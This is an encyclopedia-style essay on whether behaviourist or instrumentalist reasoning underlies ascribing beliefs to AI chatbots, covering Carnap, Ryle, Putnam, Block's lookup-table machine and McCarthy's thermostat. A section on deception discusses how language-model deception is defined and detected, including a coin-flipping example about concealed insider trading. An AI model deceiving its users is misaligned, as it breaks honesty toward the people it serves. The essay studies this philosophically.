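# Behaviourism, instrumentalism and the ascription of beliefs to AI systems

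## What it is to ascribe a belief, and what the charge says

To ascribe a belief is to say that someone or something believes a given proposition, for example that a neighbour believes the shop is shut, that the dog thinks the cat went up the tree, or that a chatbot believes Paris is the capital of France. Philosophers have long disagreed about what must be true for such an ascription to be correct. Chatbots have made the disagreement practical, because they answer questions, draw inferences and take back mistakes much as a believer would. People who ascribe beliefs to chatbots tend to give two reasons: chatbots behave as believers would, and thinking of them as believers helps predict what they will do next.

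Each of these reasons, though it sounds harmless, is close to a contested doctrine. Philosophical behaviourism, as distinct from the research programme in psychology, holds that facts about mental states are just facts about actual and potential behaviour. Instrumentalism holds that usefulness in prediction justifies talk of beliefs, and that such talk need not match any further fact. The charge of "behaviourist instrumentalism" is that anyone who ascribes beliefs to AI systems for these two reasons has taken on both doctrines, knowingly or not.

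### Beliefs, dispositions and language models

Philosophers use the word "belief" broadly. Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025), in *Belief*, define it as the attitude people have when they regard something as true, and their examples range from 2 + 2 = 4 to the existence of God. What a person regards as true is a proposition, roughly the thing that a sentence expresses. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition. Hoping, doubting and fearing are also attitudes to propositions, so one person can fear exactly what another believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006) describes the common pattern as a subject having an attitude to a proposition. Belief also differs from knowledge, since a believer can be wrong. The teaching slides of Vogt (2025), *AI and Mental States*, use the example of a hunting cat that believes there is a mouse over there,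 which it can believe even if there is no mouse.

Nobody has more than a few of their beliefs in mind at any moment. A sleeping accountant still believes that the tax return is due in April. This is one reason why many philosophers connect belief with dispositions. A disposition is a standing tendency to act or react in a certain way under certain conditions. The usual example is a glass's tendency to shatter when struck, which opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Dispositions* (2006). The glass has that tendency even if nothing ever strikes it. It also keeps the tendency when wrapped in bubble wrap, and *On Dispositional Masks* uses this case to show how something can block a disposition without removing it. Someone who keeps quiet about an unpopular opinion is arguably like the wrapped glass. We use dispositions both to explain and to predict, as when we say that one glass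 broke because it was fragile and that another would break if somebody dropped it.

A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and returns a probability for each token that might come next. These probabilities depend on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, engineers run the model on an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that it assigns higher probabilities to the tokens that actually follow. Developers then train it further, on examples of instructions with good responses and on the preferences of human raters, until it behaves like an assistant. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against picturing this second stage as a filter over a neutral core, since it changes the same weights that carry the model's knowledge and skills. After training,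 the weights stay fixed. When somebody types a question, the system samples one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats, so the same question can get different answers. A product such as a chat assistant adds standing instructions, search tools and stored notes.

It is not obvious what "the chatbot" refers to in "the chatbot believes that P". Smolin and Wilder (2026) report in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that candidates in the literature include the trained model, a single instance of it with a particular conversation history, and the model while it plays a particular persona.

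### What people use belief ascriptions for

The simplest use of ascribing a belief is to predict behaviour. Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, describes a robot that assists a nurse. One robot will roll straight to the drawer that holds a client's pills, while another will have to search the room, and it is useful to say that the first one "knows" where the pills are. Suppose somebody moves the pills while the first robot is away, and at pill time it rolls to the old drawer. We would naturally say that it thinks the pills are still there, which explains what the robot did as well as predicting it. Psychologists use much the same test to find out whether small children understand that other people can have false beliefs.

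With people, we care about more than what they will do. Schwitzgebel points out that we also want to know what a friend would feel and conclude.

Belief ascriptions matter for responsibility too, since whether somebody lied or made an honest mistake depends on what they believed when they spoke. Vogt discusses Beba Cibralic and James Mattingly's argument for extending this use to machines. The people who build an AI system are responsible for its overall design but cannot foresee each output, so it would help to say what the system represented on a given occasion. Vogt is not sure that this is enough to establish responsibility. The system may merely cause its outputs, and wanting someone to blame is a poor reason for concluding that the system is an agent.

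It is hard to say how many people mean such things literally. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, separates "ironic" ascriptions, like a reader's remark that Hamlet suspects his uncle, from "unironic" ones that the speaker would stand by if asked. Shevlin cites one survey in which roughly two thirds of participants gave ChatGPT a more than zero chance of having conscious experiences, and another, of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which about a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot to be sentient or conscious. These figures are at best an indirect guide, because both surveys asked about consciousness rather than belief, and someone can give a chance above zero while thinking it very unlikely. They do suggest that a fair number of users are not just playing along.

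### The two halves of the charge

The philosopher Schwitzgebel gives the most explicit recent statement of the charge, and he directs it at his own proposal. He suggests that people may properly credit robots and language models with "belief*", meaning the behavioural dispositions of a believer, with nothing assumed about consciousness. He then asks, "Have we fallen back into behaviorist instrumentalism?" He answers that he has about belief*, but not about belief. John Searle made an earlier form of the charge in 1980, when he complained of a leftover behaviourism in artificial intelligence research.

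The label combines two accusations. To accuse someone of behaviourism is to say that they treat belief as nothing more than behaviour. The charge of instrumentalism is that they think an ascription of belief is right only in the sense that it is useful. Each of these views is easy to confuse with a similar view that is unobjectionable.

Behaviourism as a doctrine differs from the unobjectionable practice of using behaviour as evidence. A doctor diagnoses measles from the rash, but the rash is not the measles. Similarly, one can judge what people believe by watching and listening to them while holding that the belief itself is something else, such as a state of the brain. Everybody who ascribes beliefs to other people relies on behaviour in this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Behaviorism* calls this behaviourism "loosely speaking", an attitude that the philosopher Wilfrid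 Sellars described as insisting on behavioural tests for psychological hypotheses. If someone would behave identically whether they believed that it was raining or that it was not, nobody would have grounds for ascribing one belief rather than the other. The doctrine adds that there would be no difference between the two beliefs.

The same entry describes the step from "behaviour warrants the ascription" to "believing consists in behaviour" as short and in some ways appealing, partly because people learn the word "believe" by hearing others apply it to what someone does. If behaviour is only evidence, an ascription could be false even when all the behaviour supports it, but this kind of error is impossible if belief consists in actual and potential behaviour. The step also affects explanation. Braddon-Mitchell (1998), in *Behaviourism, analytic*, imagines Brad, who flares up jealously at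 the least provocation. Ordinarily we would suppose that feeling jealous causes Brad to act this way. But if feeling jealous just is the tendency to act this way, it cannot be the cause, since nothing causes itself.

Lin's advice not to treat a fluent style as evidence of beliefs falls on the evidence side of this distinction. A behaviourist could accept it as readily as anyone else, because fluency is only a small part of the behaviour we expect of a believer.

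One can take the usefulness of ascribing beliefs as a sign that the ascriptions are true without being an instrumentalist. Shevlin recounts the best-known argument of this kind, from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Explaining people by their beliefs and desires works extremely well, and according to Fodor it works because beliefs and desires really exist, as distinct structures in the brain, which is the opposite of what instrumentalism holds. One can also measure usefulness without drawing a conclusion about what belief is. Smolin and Wilder test whether ascribing beliefs to language models helps an observer predict the models' answers, and they expressly leave open whether belief amounts to predictive success.

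With the neighbours out of the way, it is easier to see that neither half of the charge brings the other with it.

| | Usefulness is all that makes an ascription right | An ascription answers to a further fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Belief is nothing beyond behaviour** | The combined position that the charge describes: belief talk picks out patterns in behaviour, and a way of talking that predicts well enough has nothing else to get right | Analytical behaviourism: the ascription is true or false according to what the person is disposed to do, whether or not anyone finds it useful |
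| **Belief, if there is such a thing, is more than behaviour** | Hard instrumentalism: "belief" is meant to name something inside us, nothing inside us fits, and the talk is still handy | Representationalism: the ascription is true if the believer has an inner state that stands for the proposition and uses it in the right way |

Behaviourism and instrumentalism about belief can each be held without the other. An analytical behaviourist holds that there are facts about what a hermit believes, because there are facts about what the hermit would do and say, even if nobody will ever meet the hermit or need to predict any of it. Hard instrumentalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes them, think of belief talk roughly as we think of talk about the sun going down, which is convenient but strictly false. They deny that beliefs exist in any sense, so they can hardly be identifying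 beliefs with behaviour.

Some positions don't fit neatly into one cell. A softer instrumentalism, which the encyclopedia finds in the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, treats beliefs as about as real as the equator. There is no line on the ground in the Congo, yet it is true that the Congo lies on the equator. This view could belong in the top left cell or the top right, depending on how much weight one puts on "true". Shevlin notes that Dennett denied being an anti-realist.

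A working definition from AI research is about as hard to place. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, hold that a system believes something to the extent that treating it as an agent with that belief lets an observer predict what it will do. Taken alone, this looks like the top left cell, but they add two remarks that favour different readings. They say that an explicit internal representation of a proposition would perhaps be enough for believing it, which a strict behaviourist could not accept. They also say that several ascriptions may predict equally well, with no "ground truth" about which is correct, as an instrumentalist would expect. In their example, someone arrives at the office and says they left their keycard at home, and there may be no answer to whether they believe it is on the bed, in a coat pocket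 or just on some flat surface.

### What depends on the answer

Whether language models have beliefs matters most clearly for deception. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition of deception that psychologists use for people. On the adapted definition, a language model deceives when it deliberately tries to create or maintain a belief "that the LLM itself considers false". If language models have no beliefs, they never meet this definition, whatever they output. Smith and colleagues accept that an agent without beliefs cannot really mislead anyone.

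One way to avoid ascribing beliefs to the system is to define deception by its effects. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts behaviour as deceptive when it induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes that suit the system's objectives, "regardless of mental-state analogues". This definition requires only the audience to have beliefs, although "objectives" is still a partly mental term. Philosophers already disagreed about the human case. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) cites some who require the deceiver to know or believe that the message is false and others who do not.

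Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives an example of how judging deception by outputs alone can go wrong. A program flips two fair coins. The first determines whether it announces that it will trade on inside information, and the second whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. In a quarter of the runs it announces that it will trade and won't admit it. Those runs look like deceit, but nothing in the program selects the false report for its effect on the user, or for any other reason. Shkolnikov concludes that behaviour can be evidence of a deceptive mechanism without being one.

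The example shows less about behaviourism than it might seem to. A behaviourist considers everything a system would do, and over many runs the coin-flipper does not behave like a deceiver, because its reports are unconnected with its trades. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) sets out a purely behavioural definition, from Ward and colleagues, that can capture this. They replace belief with "acceptance", and on their definition an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it observes that the proposition is true and would act differently if it observed that it was false. A tester can check this by changing the inputs. The coin-flipper's second announcement stays the same whichever way the first coin lands, so it gives no ground for ascribing any belief about the trade. Some safety researchers therefore already use a behaviourally defined substitute for belief, and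 the charge applies to them once they drop the substitute's name and write "believes".

*AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that, on a wide range of accounts of belief and desire, "language agents" (systems built around a language model) can have both. If that is right, it also bears on whether things can go well or badly for such systems. Courts, too, may have to decide whether a chatbot engaged in deliberate deceit. Shevlin doubts that they need a theory of belief for that. He would rather look to the standards by which people already interpret one another, provided that the chatbot's behaviour is stable across contexts. Someone who agrees with Shevlin will find the charge less worrying from the start.

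### Four accounts of belief

Four accounts differ on what an ascription of belief has to get right. According to behaviourism, to believe something is to have the pattern of actual and potential behaviour characteristic of believing it. According to instrumentalism, an ascription is justified by its usefulness in prediction and need not match any further fact. According to functionalism, to believe something is to be in a state with a certain causal role. Perception and inference typically produce the state, and it combines with desires to produce action. According to interpretivism, to believe something is to be correctly interpretable as believing it. The accounts overlap, and some philosophers hold more than one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes Dennett as an interpretivist and also reads him as a functionalist and a soft instrumentalist.

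## Behaviourism: belief as a pattern of behaviour

Behaviourism is the easiest of the four accounts to state as a procedure. It starts with everything a person does and would do in various circumstances, then applies a rule that pairs each belief with a pattern of behaviour. If the person's behaviour fits the pattern, the person has the belief. Brain activity and inner feelings of conviction matter only through the behaviour they lead to.

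A rule for the belief that it is raining would have this form: a person believes that it is raining if and only if, in circumstances C₁, the person would do B₁, in circumstances C₂ would do B₂, and so on. The descriptions of the circumstances and behaviour can't mention mental states, such as what the person wants or notices, because the rule would then explain belief in terms of other mental states, which need explaining just as much.

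### Carnap and Hempel's translations

The rule began as a claim about language. Around 1930 the philosophers of the Vienna Circle were trying to rid science of untestable statements. One of them, Rudolf Carnap, argued in *Psychology in Physical Language* (1932/33) that every sentence of psychology can be translated into a sentence about physical occurrences. He counted two sentences as translations of each other if each follows from the other, so that any observation that confirms one also confirms the other. Psychologists could keep their usual terms as long as definitions linked them to physical ones.

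Carnap's main example compares "Mr A is now excited" with "This wooden support is very firm". A firm support has a structure that lets it carry a light load without noticeably bending, and nobody thinks there is also a hidden firmness behind this structure. In the same way, according to Carnap, to call Mr A excited is to say that his body is in a certain physical state, which we can recognise by his fast pulse and breathing, his vehement and unsatisfactory answers to questions, and his agitated movements when provoked. The claim that there is a further excitement behind this state adds something that no observer could test for, and Carnap held that the untestable part of a statement is meaningless.

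Carnap was willing to ask Mr A and use his answer, but only as one physical event that is a sign of another. He described speech as "acoustic phenomena that issue from the mouths of certain vertebrates", and thought we may rely on a speaker's reports to the extent that we have found the speaker trustworthy. By this standard, a chatbot's statement that it believes something is one more piece of its behaviour, with no special authority over the rest.

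Carl Hempel's version is closer to what people now mean by behaviourism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his translation of "Paul has a toothache", which includes that Paul weeps and makes certain gestures, and that when asked what is the matter, he utters the words "I have a toothache". This reads like a list of symptoms, whereas Carnap's translation still mentions a state of the body, identified by what the body tends to do.

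Behaviourists took their model from arithmetic, where logicians had worked out in detail how to replace talk of numbers with talk of sets, for instance by treating the number two as the set of all two-membered sets. Putnam (1965) observes in *Brains and Behavior* that nobody ever worked out even one such replacement for talk of minds. Carnap and Hempel themselves gave up the project when they abandoned the theory of meaning behind it. They came to think that psychological terms work like the theoretical terms of physics, which connect with observation loosely and as a group, so that no term needs its own list of observations.

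Behaviourists could also retreat to the weaker claim that, although mental talk may be too vague for exact translation, the meaning of "pain" still guarantees that people in pain normally wince or cry out. Putnam reports that many philosophers of the time held something like this, and he uses his own examples to argue against this weaker claim.

### Ryle's many-sided dispositions

Hempel's list is short, and a list for any belief would have to be much longer. The Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle explained why in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Some dispositions are "single-track". Being brittle, for example, is little more than shattering when struck. Hardness shows itself in more ways. A hard object resists pressure, makes a sharp sound when struck, hurts us when we bump into it and makes springy things bounce off. Ryle thought that belief was like hardness in this respect. To be satisfied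 that a man believes the earth is round, we would want to find him drawing conclusions from it, imagining things accordingly and acting on it. He need not go around repeating the sentence to himself, and doing so would not be enough to satisfy us.

Ryle's best example is a skater who keeps telling everyone that the ice will hold, but stays near the edge of the pond, calls his children away from the middle and keeps looking at the life-belts. Despite what he says, he doubts that the ice is safe.

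This matters for anything whose main ability is producing sentences. Ryle mentions a parrot that squawks "Socrates is mortal" just after somebody has stated premises from which it follows. According to Ryle, we refuse to credit the parrot with logic because of what else it can and cannot do, not because we suspect that some hidden act of reasoning is missing. Similarly, we find out whether a soldier's bull's eye was luck by letting him shoot again with a stronger wind, a different range or a moving target. The corresponding test for a chatbot is to reword the question, ask what follows from the answer, and check whether the replies are consistent.

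Scholars dispute whether Ryle was a behaviourist. They usually read him as a "soft" one, who translates talk about the mind into statements about what people would do, and who allows those statements to describe actions such as "paying a debt" rather than only bodily movements. Some of his own statements suggest this reading, such as his claim that when we credit people with qualities of mind we are referring to their "overt acts and utterances themselves". According to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on him, he expected to be called a behaviourist.

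The later version, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, argues that the label "behaviourist" is wrong. Ryle's list of what a believer does includes imagining, which someone can do while sitting perfectly still. The list is also endless, so it cannot serve as a translation of statements about belief into statements about behaviour. On this reading, "Jones believes the earth is round" is what Ryle called an inference ticket, which entitles us to expect certain things of Jones without describing a state he is in. Such tickets are usefully vague. We still say that John knows French even if he failed to answer in French when he was drunk or asleep.

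The second reading seems to fit more of the text. It also protects Ryle from the most damaging objection to Carnap and Hempel, because someone who is not offering a translation may use mental words freely. But Ryle then gives us no way to decide what someone believes from a description of their behaviour that uses no mental words. Dispositional accounts of belief have outlasted the dispute. *Dispositionalism and Realism* (2025), for example, recommends such an analysis to a philosopher who doubts that beliefs are real.

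### The umbrella and the circle

Suppose we want a translation without mental words and try the obvious one for Ann, who is about to leave the house.

1. Ann believes that it is raining = if Ann goes out, she takes an umbrella.

This fails if Ann likes getting wet. We can add a condition.

2. Ann believes that it is raining = if Ann goes out and wants to stay dry, she takes an umbrella.

The rule now contains the word "wants", which we must also translate into terms of behaviour. People who want to stay dry take umbrellas, but only when they think they will need them.

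3. Ann wants to stay dry = if Ann goes out and believes that it is raining, she takes an umbrella.

If we replace "wants to stay dry" in the second line with the right-hand side of the third, "believes that it is raining" appears in its own definition. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach each published this kind of objection in 1957. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the umbrella example and calls it the most influential technical argument against logical behaviourism.

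Making the conditions more detailed does not help much, because each added condition brings in another belief or desire. Ann also has to believe that the object in the stand is an umbrella, that it isn't broken and that nobody is waiting outside with a car. The philosopher Ned Block makes the same point about desire in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). A man who wants an ice cream cone will reach for the one in front of him only if he believes it is ice cream and not, say, axle grease, and doesn't mind owing a favour in return.

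A behaviourist might try to replace "wants" in the rule with Ann's answer when she is asked whether she wants to stay dry. But her "yes" shows that she does only if she understands the question and is sincere. Putnam raises this difficulty about reports of pain, arguing that sincerity would itself have to be definable by overt behaviour and that nobody has shown that it is.

What a person does depends on both their beliefs and their desires, so the same behaviour can fit different combinations of the two. Ann might carry an umbrella because she believes it is raining and wants to stay dry, or because she believes the sun is fierce and wants shade. Watching her for longer will usually rule out one of these, because we can assume that she wants roughly what other people want. Behaviour can therefore still be evidence of belief, but the objection does seem to show that no single belief has its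 own pattern of behaviour. Functionalists later avoided the circularity by defining all of a mind's states together, as inner causes of behaviour.

### Super-Spartans and perfect actors

The umbrella example shows that we cannot state the rule without mental words. Putnam tried to show, more strongly, that a mental state can exist without any of the relevant behaviour. He imagines "super-spartans", who feel pain as we do and dislike it as much, but think it important never to wince or groan. They admit to pain only in pleasant, calm voices. After millions of years, their children are born sharing the adults' views, so not even the babies cry. In the final version, people have stopped talking about pain altogether and pretend not to know the word. One of them might still think to himself that he will scream if this goes on another minute, and that he must not disgrace the family. If the story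 makes sense, then nothing follows from "X is in pain" about what X will do, or even what X will normally do, and the weaker form of behaviourism fails along with the stronger one.

Behaviourists objected that nobody could tell these people from people who feel nothing, and that the difference is therefore empty. Putnam replied that there could be ways to tell other than watching them. If we learned to decode a person's unspoken thoughts from waves coming from the brain, and then decoded the same kind of waves from the super-spartans, we would discover that they feel pain. A behaviourist could still insist that the waves might mean something different in super-spartans, but one could equally insist that the laws of physics might be different on the sun. Scientists are right not to wait for every such possibility to be ruled out before drawing conclusions.

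In the opposite case, perfect actors groan, limp and ask for aspirin in all the right circumstances but feel no pain. Together, the two cases are meant to show that pain behaviour is neither necessary nor sufficient for pain.

It is less clear how far either case applies to belief. When we imagine pain without the behaviour, we imagine that the hurting remains, but a belief need not feel like anything. If someone's supposed belief that the shop is shut never crossed their mind and would not affect what they did in any circumstances, it is hard to say what would remain of the belief.

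Putnam's super-spartans also have a hidden belief, since they know they are in pain but don't show it. A behaviourist can answer that they are still disposed to say so, but something blocks the disposition, as bubble wrap stops a glass from breaking. If one of them changed his mind about the importance of hiding pain, he would tell us he was in pain. But that condition is about his beliefs, so the behaviourist is again explaining one belief in terms of another. Paralysis is easier for the behaviourist to explain. A paralysed woman who wants to move is disposed to move if able, and we can describe the obstacle in purely physical terms, as a severed spinal cord or a dose of curare (a drug that paralyses the muscles).

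The example of a perfect actor applies better to AI systems. A spy might spend her life posing as a devout believer in a foreign religion, arguing for it well, raising her children in it and never slipping. She disbelieves the religion but has an overwhelming wish to seem a believer. We might catch her by finding circumstances in which the wish would lapse, but we can always imagine a stronger wish. So behaving like someone with a given belief does not seem to be enough for having it. But the spy can pretend only because she has many other beliefs, including beliefs about her mission and about what real believers do. Her case therefore gives us no reason to think that something could behave in every way as if it had beliefs and yet have none.

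### Block's table of replies

Block noticed this gap. It is easy to imagine someone faking pain perfectly, but hard to see how something with no intelligence could fake intelligence perfectly. (By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being unusually clever.) His 1981 paper offers an example, a machine that philosophers have since nicknamed "Blockhead". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* notes that people often present it as a decisive objection to the idea that passing Alan Turing's test is enough for having a mind. In that test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

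Block first makes the behaviourist's position as strong as he can. Human judges are too easy to fool. A very simple program by Joseph Weizenbaum imitated a psychiatrist by reacting to key words such as "father", and Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block therefore removes the judge and has the behaviourist define intelligence as the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He says "capacity" instead of "disposition" so that the definition includes paralysed people and intelligent beings who choose to appear unintelligent.

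The number of sequences of sentences that someone could type in an hour is very large but finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers going through them and keeping those in which one party's contributions make sense, perhaps as the replies that an imaginary Aunt Bertha would give. The machine stores the result. When you type a sentence, it finds all the stored conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the second line. When you answer, it finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and carries on in the same way. It will say something sensible whatever you type, but according to Block it has the intelligence of a toaster, and any wit in its replies belongs to the programmer who thought of them.

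Block claims that at least one way of producing the behaviour, looking up what somebody else has already worked out, does not count as thinking. He compares this to a man called Jones who plays two chess grandmasters at once and does brilliantly, because he copies each one's moves against the other. Block does not claim that thinking things must work as we do, or that any intelligence a machine shows must belong to its builders. He accepts that a machine with general ways of learning and solving problems would have intelligence of its own.

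The argument is about intelligence, but it extends naturally to belief. When asked about France, the table will answer that Paris is the capital, correct anyone who says Lyon and explain how to get there. If it doesn't think, it presumably doesn't believe any of this. Yet it has all of a believer's verbal dispositions, at least for an hour, so it arguably has belief* as well. Block adds that the machine could have a body. An intelligent being's senses might deliver only finitely many distinguishable inputs in a given time, as a film camera does, so programmers could in principle list those too and store a suitable movement for each.

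Behaviourists have two replies. The first, from *Behaviorism and psychologism*, is that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. Its behaviour does differ from a person's, since its recordings run out after an hour and a person can keep talking. Block answers that a large enough table of recordings could in principle cover a test of any fixed length. The second reply is that what is possible in principle matters very little here, because the table would be too big to exist.

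A table listing every possible conversation would be enormous. A language model's vocabulary typically has about 50,000 tokens, so a conversation of 1,000 tokens, or perhaps 750 words, could be any of 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ strings, which is about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹. Most of these are gibberish, and a smaller table could store just one reply for each thing the user might type. If half the tokens belong to the user, that still leaves about 10²³⁴⁹ cases. Even a user who chose between only two tokens at each position could produce about 10¹⁵⁰ different inputs. For comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms, and a ten-trillion-parameter network has 10¹³ parameters.

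A language model therefore cannot be Block's table. It has far too little storage to hold a separate reply for each conversation, so it must compute most of its replies from something more compact that it uses across many conversations. It may still have memorised particular passages, and when it recites one, any wit belongs to the passage's author, just as Block attributed the table's wit to its programmer.

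The absence of a table of answers doesn't show whether the model believes what it outputs. A pocket calculator can add any two eight-digit numbers, nearly 10¹⁶ possible sums, without such a table, but few people would say that it believes the results. Ruling out the table removes one reason for denying that language models have beliefs, but we would need a further argument to show that what they do instead is enough for belief.

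Behaviourists can't defend their view by appealing to the size of the table either. If belief is just a pattern of actual and potential behaviour, then anything with that pattern has beliefs, however absurdly large it has to be. A behaviourist can fairly say that our intuitions about such an object are worthless, but behaviourism is a claim about what belief is, and such claims normally have to hold for imaginary cases too.

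### What the verdict is for AI systems

On a behaviourist view, whether a chatbot that only reads and writes text has a belief depends on which behaviour the belief requires. Suppose believing that Paris is the capital of France requires only verbal behaviour, such as answering correctly however the question is worded, drawing the right conclusions and objecting to wrong ones. Today's chatbots do this about as well as most people. A behaviourist who accepts this requirement has to say that they believe it. The behaviourist cannot object that the system is "only predicting tokens", because that, even if true, describes how the system produces its behaviour, which is irrelevant under behaviourism.

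Other beliefs show more in what people do. Someone who believes it is raining hurries across the street and brings in the washing, which a text-only model never does. If such behaviour counts, the model has only a small part of the pattern. One could say that it *would* bring in the washing if it had arms, just as the paralysed woman would move if she could. But when the curare wears off, she regains movements that were already hers. Engineers would have to add software to give a model arms, and perhaps train it further, and it isn't clear whether this would reveal dispositions the model already had or create a new system with new ones. Many models can now also run programs, send messages and buy things. A model that reads the forecast and moves the picnic indoors has at least some of the non-verbal part of the pattern.

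It is also unclear whether a chatbot that emits the tokens "It is raining" has asserted that it is raining. The same problem arises for people. Block points out that a series of motions might be throwing or a dance to get rid of ants, depending on its mental cause. Descriptions such as "asserts" and "corrects" may therefore bring in the mental states that the rule was supposed to do without. We can avoid the problem by describing only the strings of characters, but then the rule has to list every string, in every language, that would count as saying that it is raining.

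A behaviourist has more behaviour to go on with a robot. Schwitzgebel's nursing robot rolls straight to the drawer where the pills are, which we can describe without mental words. If it also talks, we can check its words against its movements. A robot that says the pills are in the drawer while it searches the cupboard is like Ryle's skater, and a behaviourist should say that it does not clearly believe either thing. A behaviourist would also give the same verdict on two robots that behaved alike, even if one ran on an enormous lookup table like Block's and the other kept track of where it had put things.

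The circularity remains, however, because rolling to the drawer shows a belief about the pills only if the robot is trying to fetch them. We can't rely on its owners' instructions to identify its goal, since they are not part of its behaviour and the robot might not be following them. To work out the goal from its movements, we have to assume something about where it takes the pills to be. So when it rolls to the wrong drawer, it may be mistaken about where the pills are, or it may be heading for the charging point next to the drawer.

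## Instrumentalism: belief talk as a tool for prediction

Instrumentalists ascribe a belief to a system when doing so helps them predict its behaviour, and they accept any evidence that improves the predictions. If a nursing robot rolls to the wrong drawer, an instrumentalist can assume either that it is mistaken about the pills or that it wants to recharge, and keep whichever assumption better predicts what it does next. If both predict equally well, the instrumentalist can use either, because on this view predictive success is the only standard for an ascription.

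The circularity that troubled the behaviourist is harmless for the instrumentalist, who does not try to define beliefs or wishes in terms of behaviour. The instrumentalist can use Ann's belief that it is raining and her wish to stay dry together to predict what she will do.

### Useful posits in science

Instrumentalism is also a view about scientific theories. Theories often mention things that nobody can observe directly. Instrumentalists hold that a theory is justified in including such things if they help to predict what we can observe, whether or not they exist. An early example is the unsigned preface that the theologian Andreas Osiander added to Copernicus's 1543 book, which argued that the earth moves round the sun. Osiander wrote that an astronomer's hypotheses need not be true, or even probable, as long as the calculations fit the observations. Realists about science reply that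 a theory that keeps predicting correctly is probably at least roughly true.

Someone can use a convenient falsehood without being an instrumentalist. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) points out that engineers mostly use Newton's mechanics rather than Einstein's, and that some models treat people in markets as perfectly rational and informed. The engineers can still be realists, because Einstein's theory describes the same motions more accurately and lets them calculate how far off Newton's is. An instrumentalist about belief denies that there is a more accurate account of what someone believes than the convenient one.

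Economics also uses "as-if" psychology, which describes something as if it had mental states without claiming that it has them. The blogger pauldfr's *What does it mean to have a mind?* gives the example of revealed preference. Economists observe what people choose and take the choices to settle what they prefer. If a shopper buys pears when apples cost the same, she prefers pears, and nobody needs to look for a state of preferring in her head. The theory still has some content, because her choices might be too erratic to fit any stable ranking. If they are consistent, the economist can predict her shopping as if she consulted a list of everything on sale in order of preference. The drawback, as pauldfr notes, is that on this theory nobody can choose something they don't prefer, so a shopper who reaches for the pears and picks up quinces by mistake counts as preferring quinces.

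If this is strictly a definition, it is behaviourism about preference, because the choices make the ascription true. It becomes instrumentalism if the economist adds that the ranking is only a device for predicting sales and doesn't describe anything.

### McCarthy's thermostat

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) says that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate if it conveys the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He treats usefulness as a separate question, which depends on whether the ascription helps us understand how the machine is built, predict what it will do, or repair it.

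McCarthy argues that ascribing beliefs to a program can be useful even to somebody who has its complete listing. The program's state at a given moment is usually hidden, a full simulation may be a billion times too slow, and the ascribed beliefs may be closer than the code to what the designer had in mind. Suppose a shared computer refuses to run someone's program. An engineer can ask whether the system believes that this user's quota has run out, or that it has just run the program, and can often check either possibility while knowing little about the system's internal workings.

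McCarthy calls all these reasons epistemological, meaning they come from limits on what we can find out and calculate. This is a problem for pure instrumentalism, because someone who could run the simulation instantly would gain much less from talking about the computer's beliefs. If usefulness were all that made an ascription right, the same ascription could be right for the engineer and serve no purpose for someone who can calculate faster, and there would be no answer to the question of what the computer believes. McCarthy's own position is safer because his test of legitimacy makes no reference to who benefits.

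McCarthy's best-known example is a thermostat, which he chose partly to provoke. It turns the heating off when the room is a degree above the chosen temperature and on when it is a degree below. McCarthy ascribes three possible beliefs to it, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He doesn't ascribe to it any beliefs about whether the heating is on, who won the battle of Waterloo, or its own beliefs. He admits that we can understand thermostats well without ascribing beliefs or goals to them. Still, when it was too hot upstairs in his house, he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that the rooms were cold or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was. The cause turned out to be a stuck valve, and neither thermostat was mistaken.

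The thermostat probably fails McCarthy's test of legitimacy, because ascribing a belief to it conveys little of the information that the same ascription conveys about a person. If we hear that Ann believes the room is too cold, we learn that she may fetch a jumper, complain, or be surprised to see somebody take off a coat. The same statement about the thermostat means only that it is signalling to the furnace. McCarthy himself says that we need not credit the thermostat with understanding the concept "too cold".

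Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, thought the thermostat example refuted the theory behind it. His target was "strong AI", the view that a suitably programmed computer literally has mental states. According to Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats don't, so if a theory implies that thermostats have beliefs, that is a counterexample to the theory. Such a theory also cannot explain what distinguishes minds from thermostats and livers, since it gives the "hunk of metal on the wall" beliefs in the same sense as our children. Real beliefs can be strong or weak, anxious or secure, dogmatic or superstitious, and he thinks a thermostat has nothing of the kind. He says that he is asserting this rather than arguing for it.

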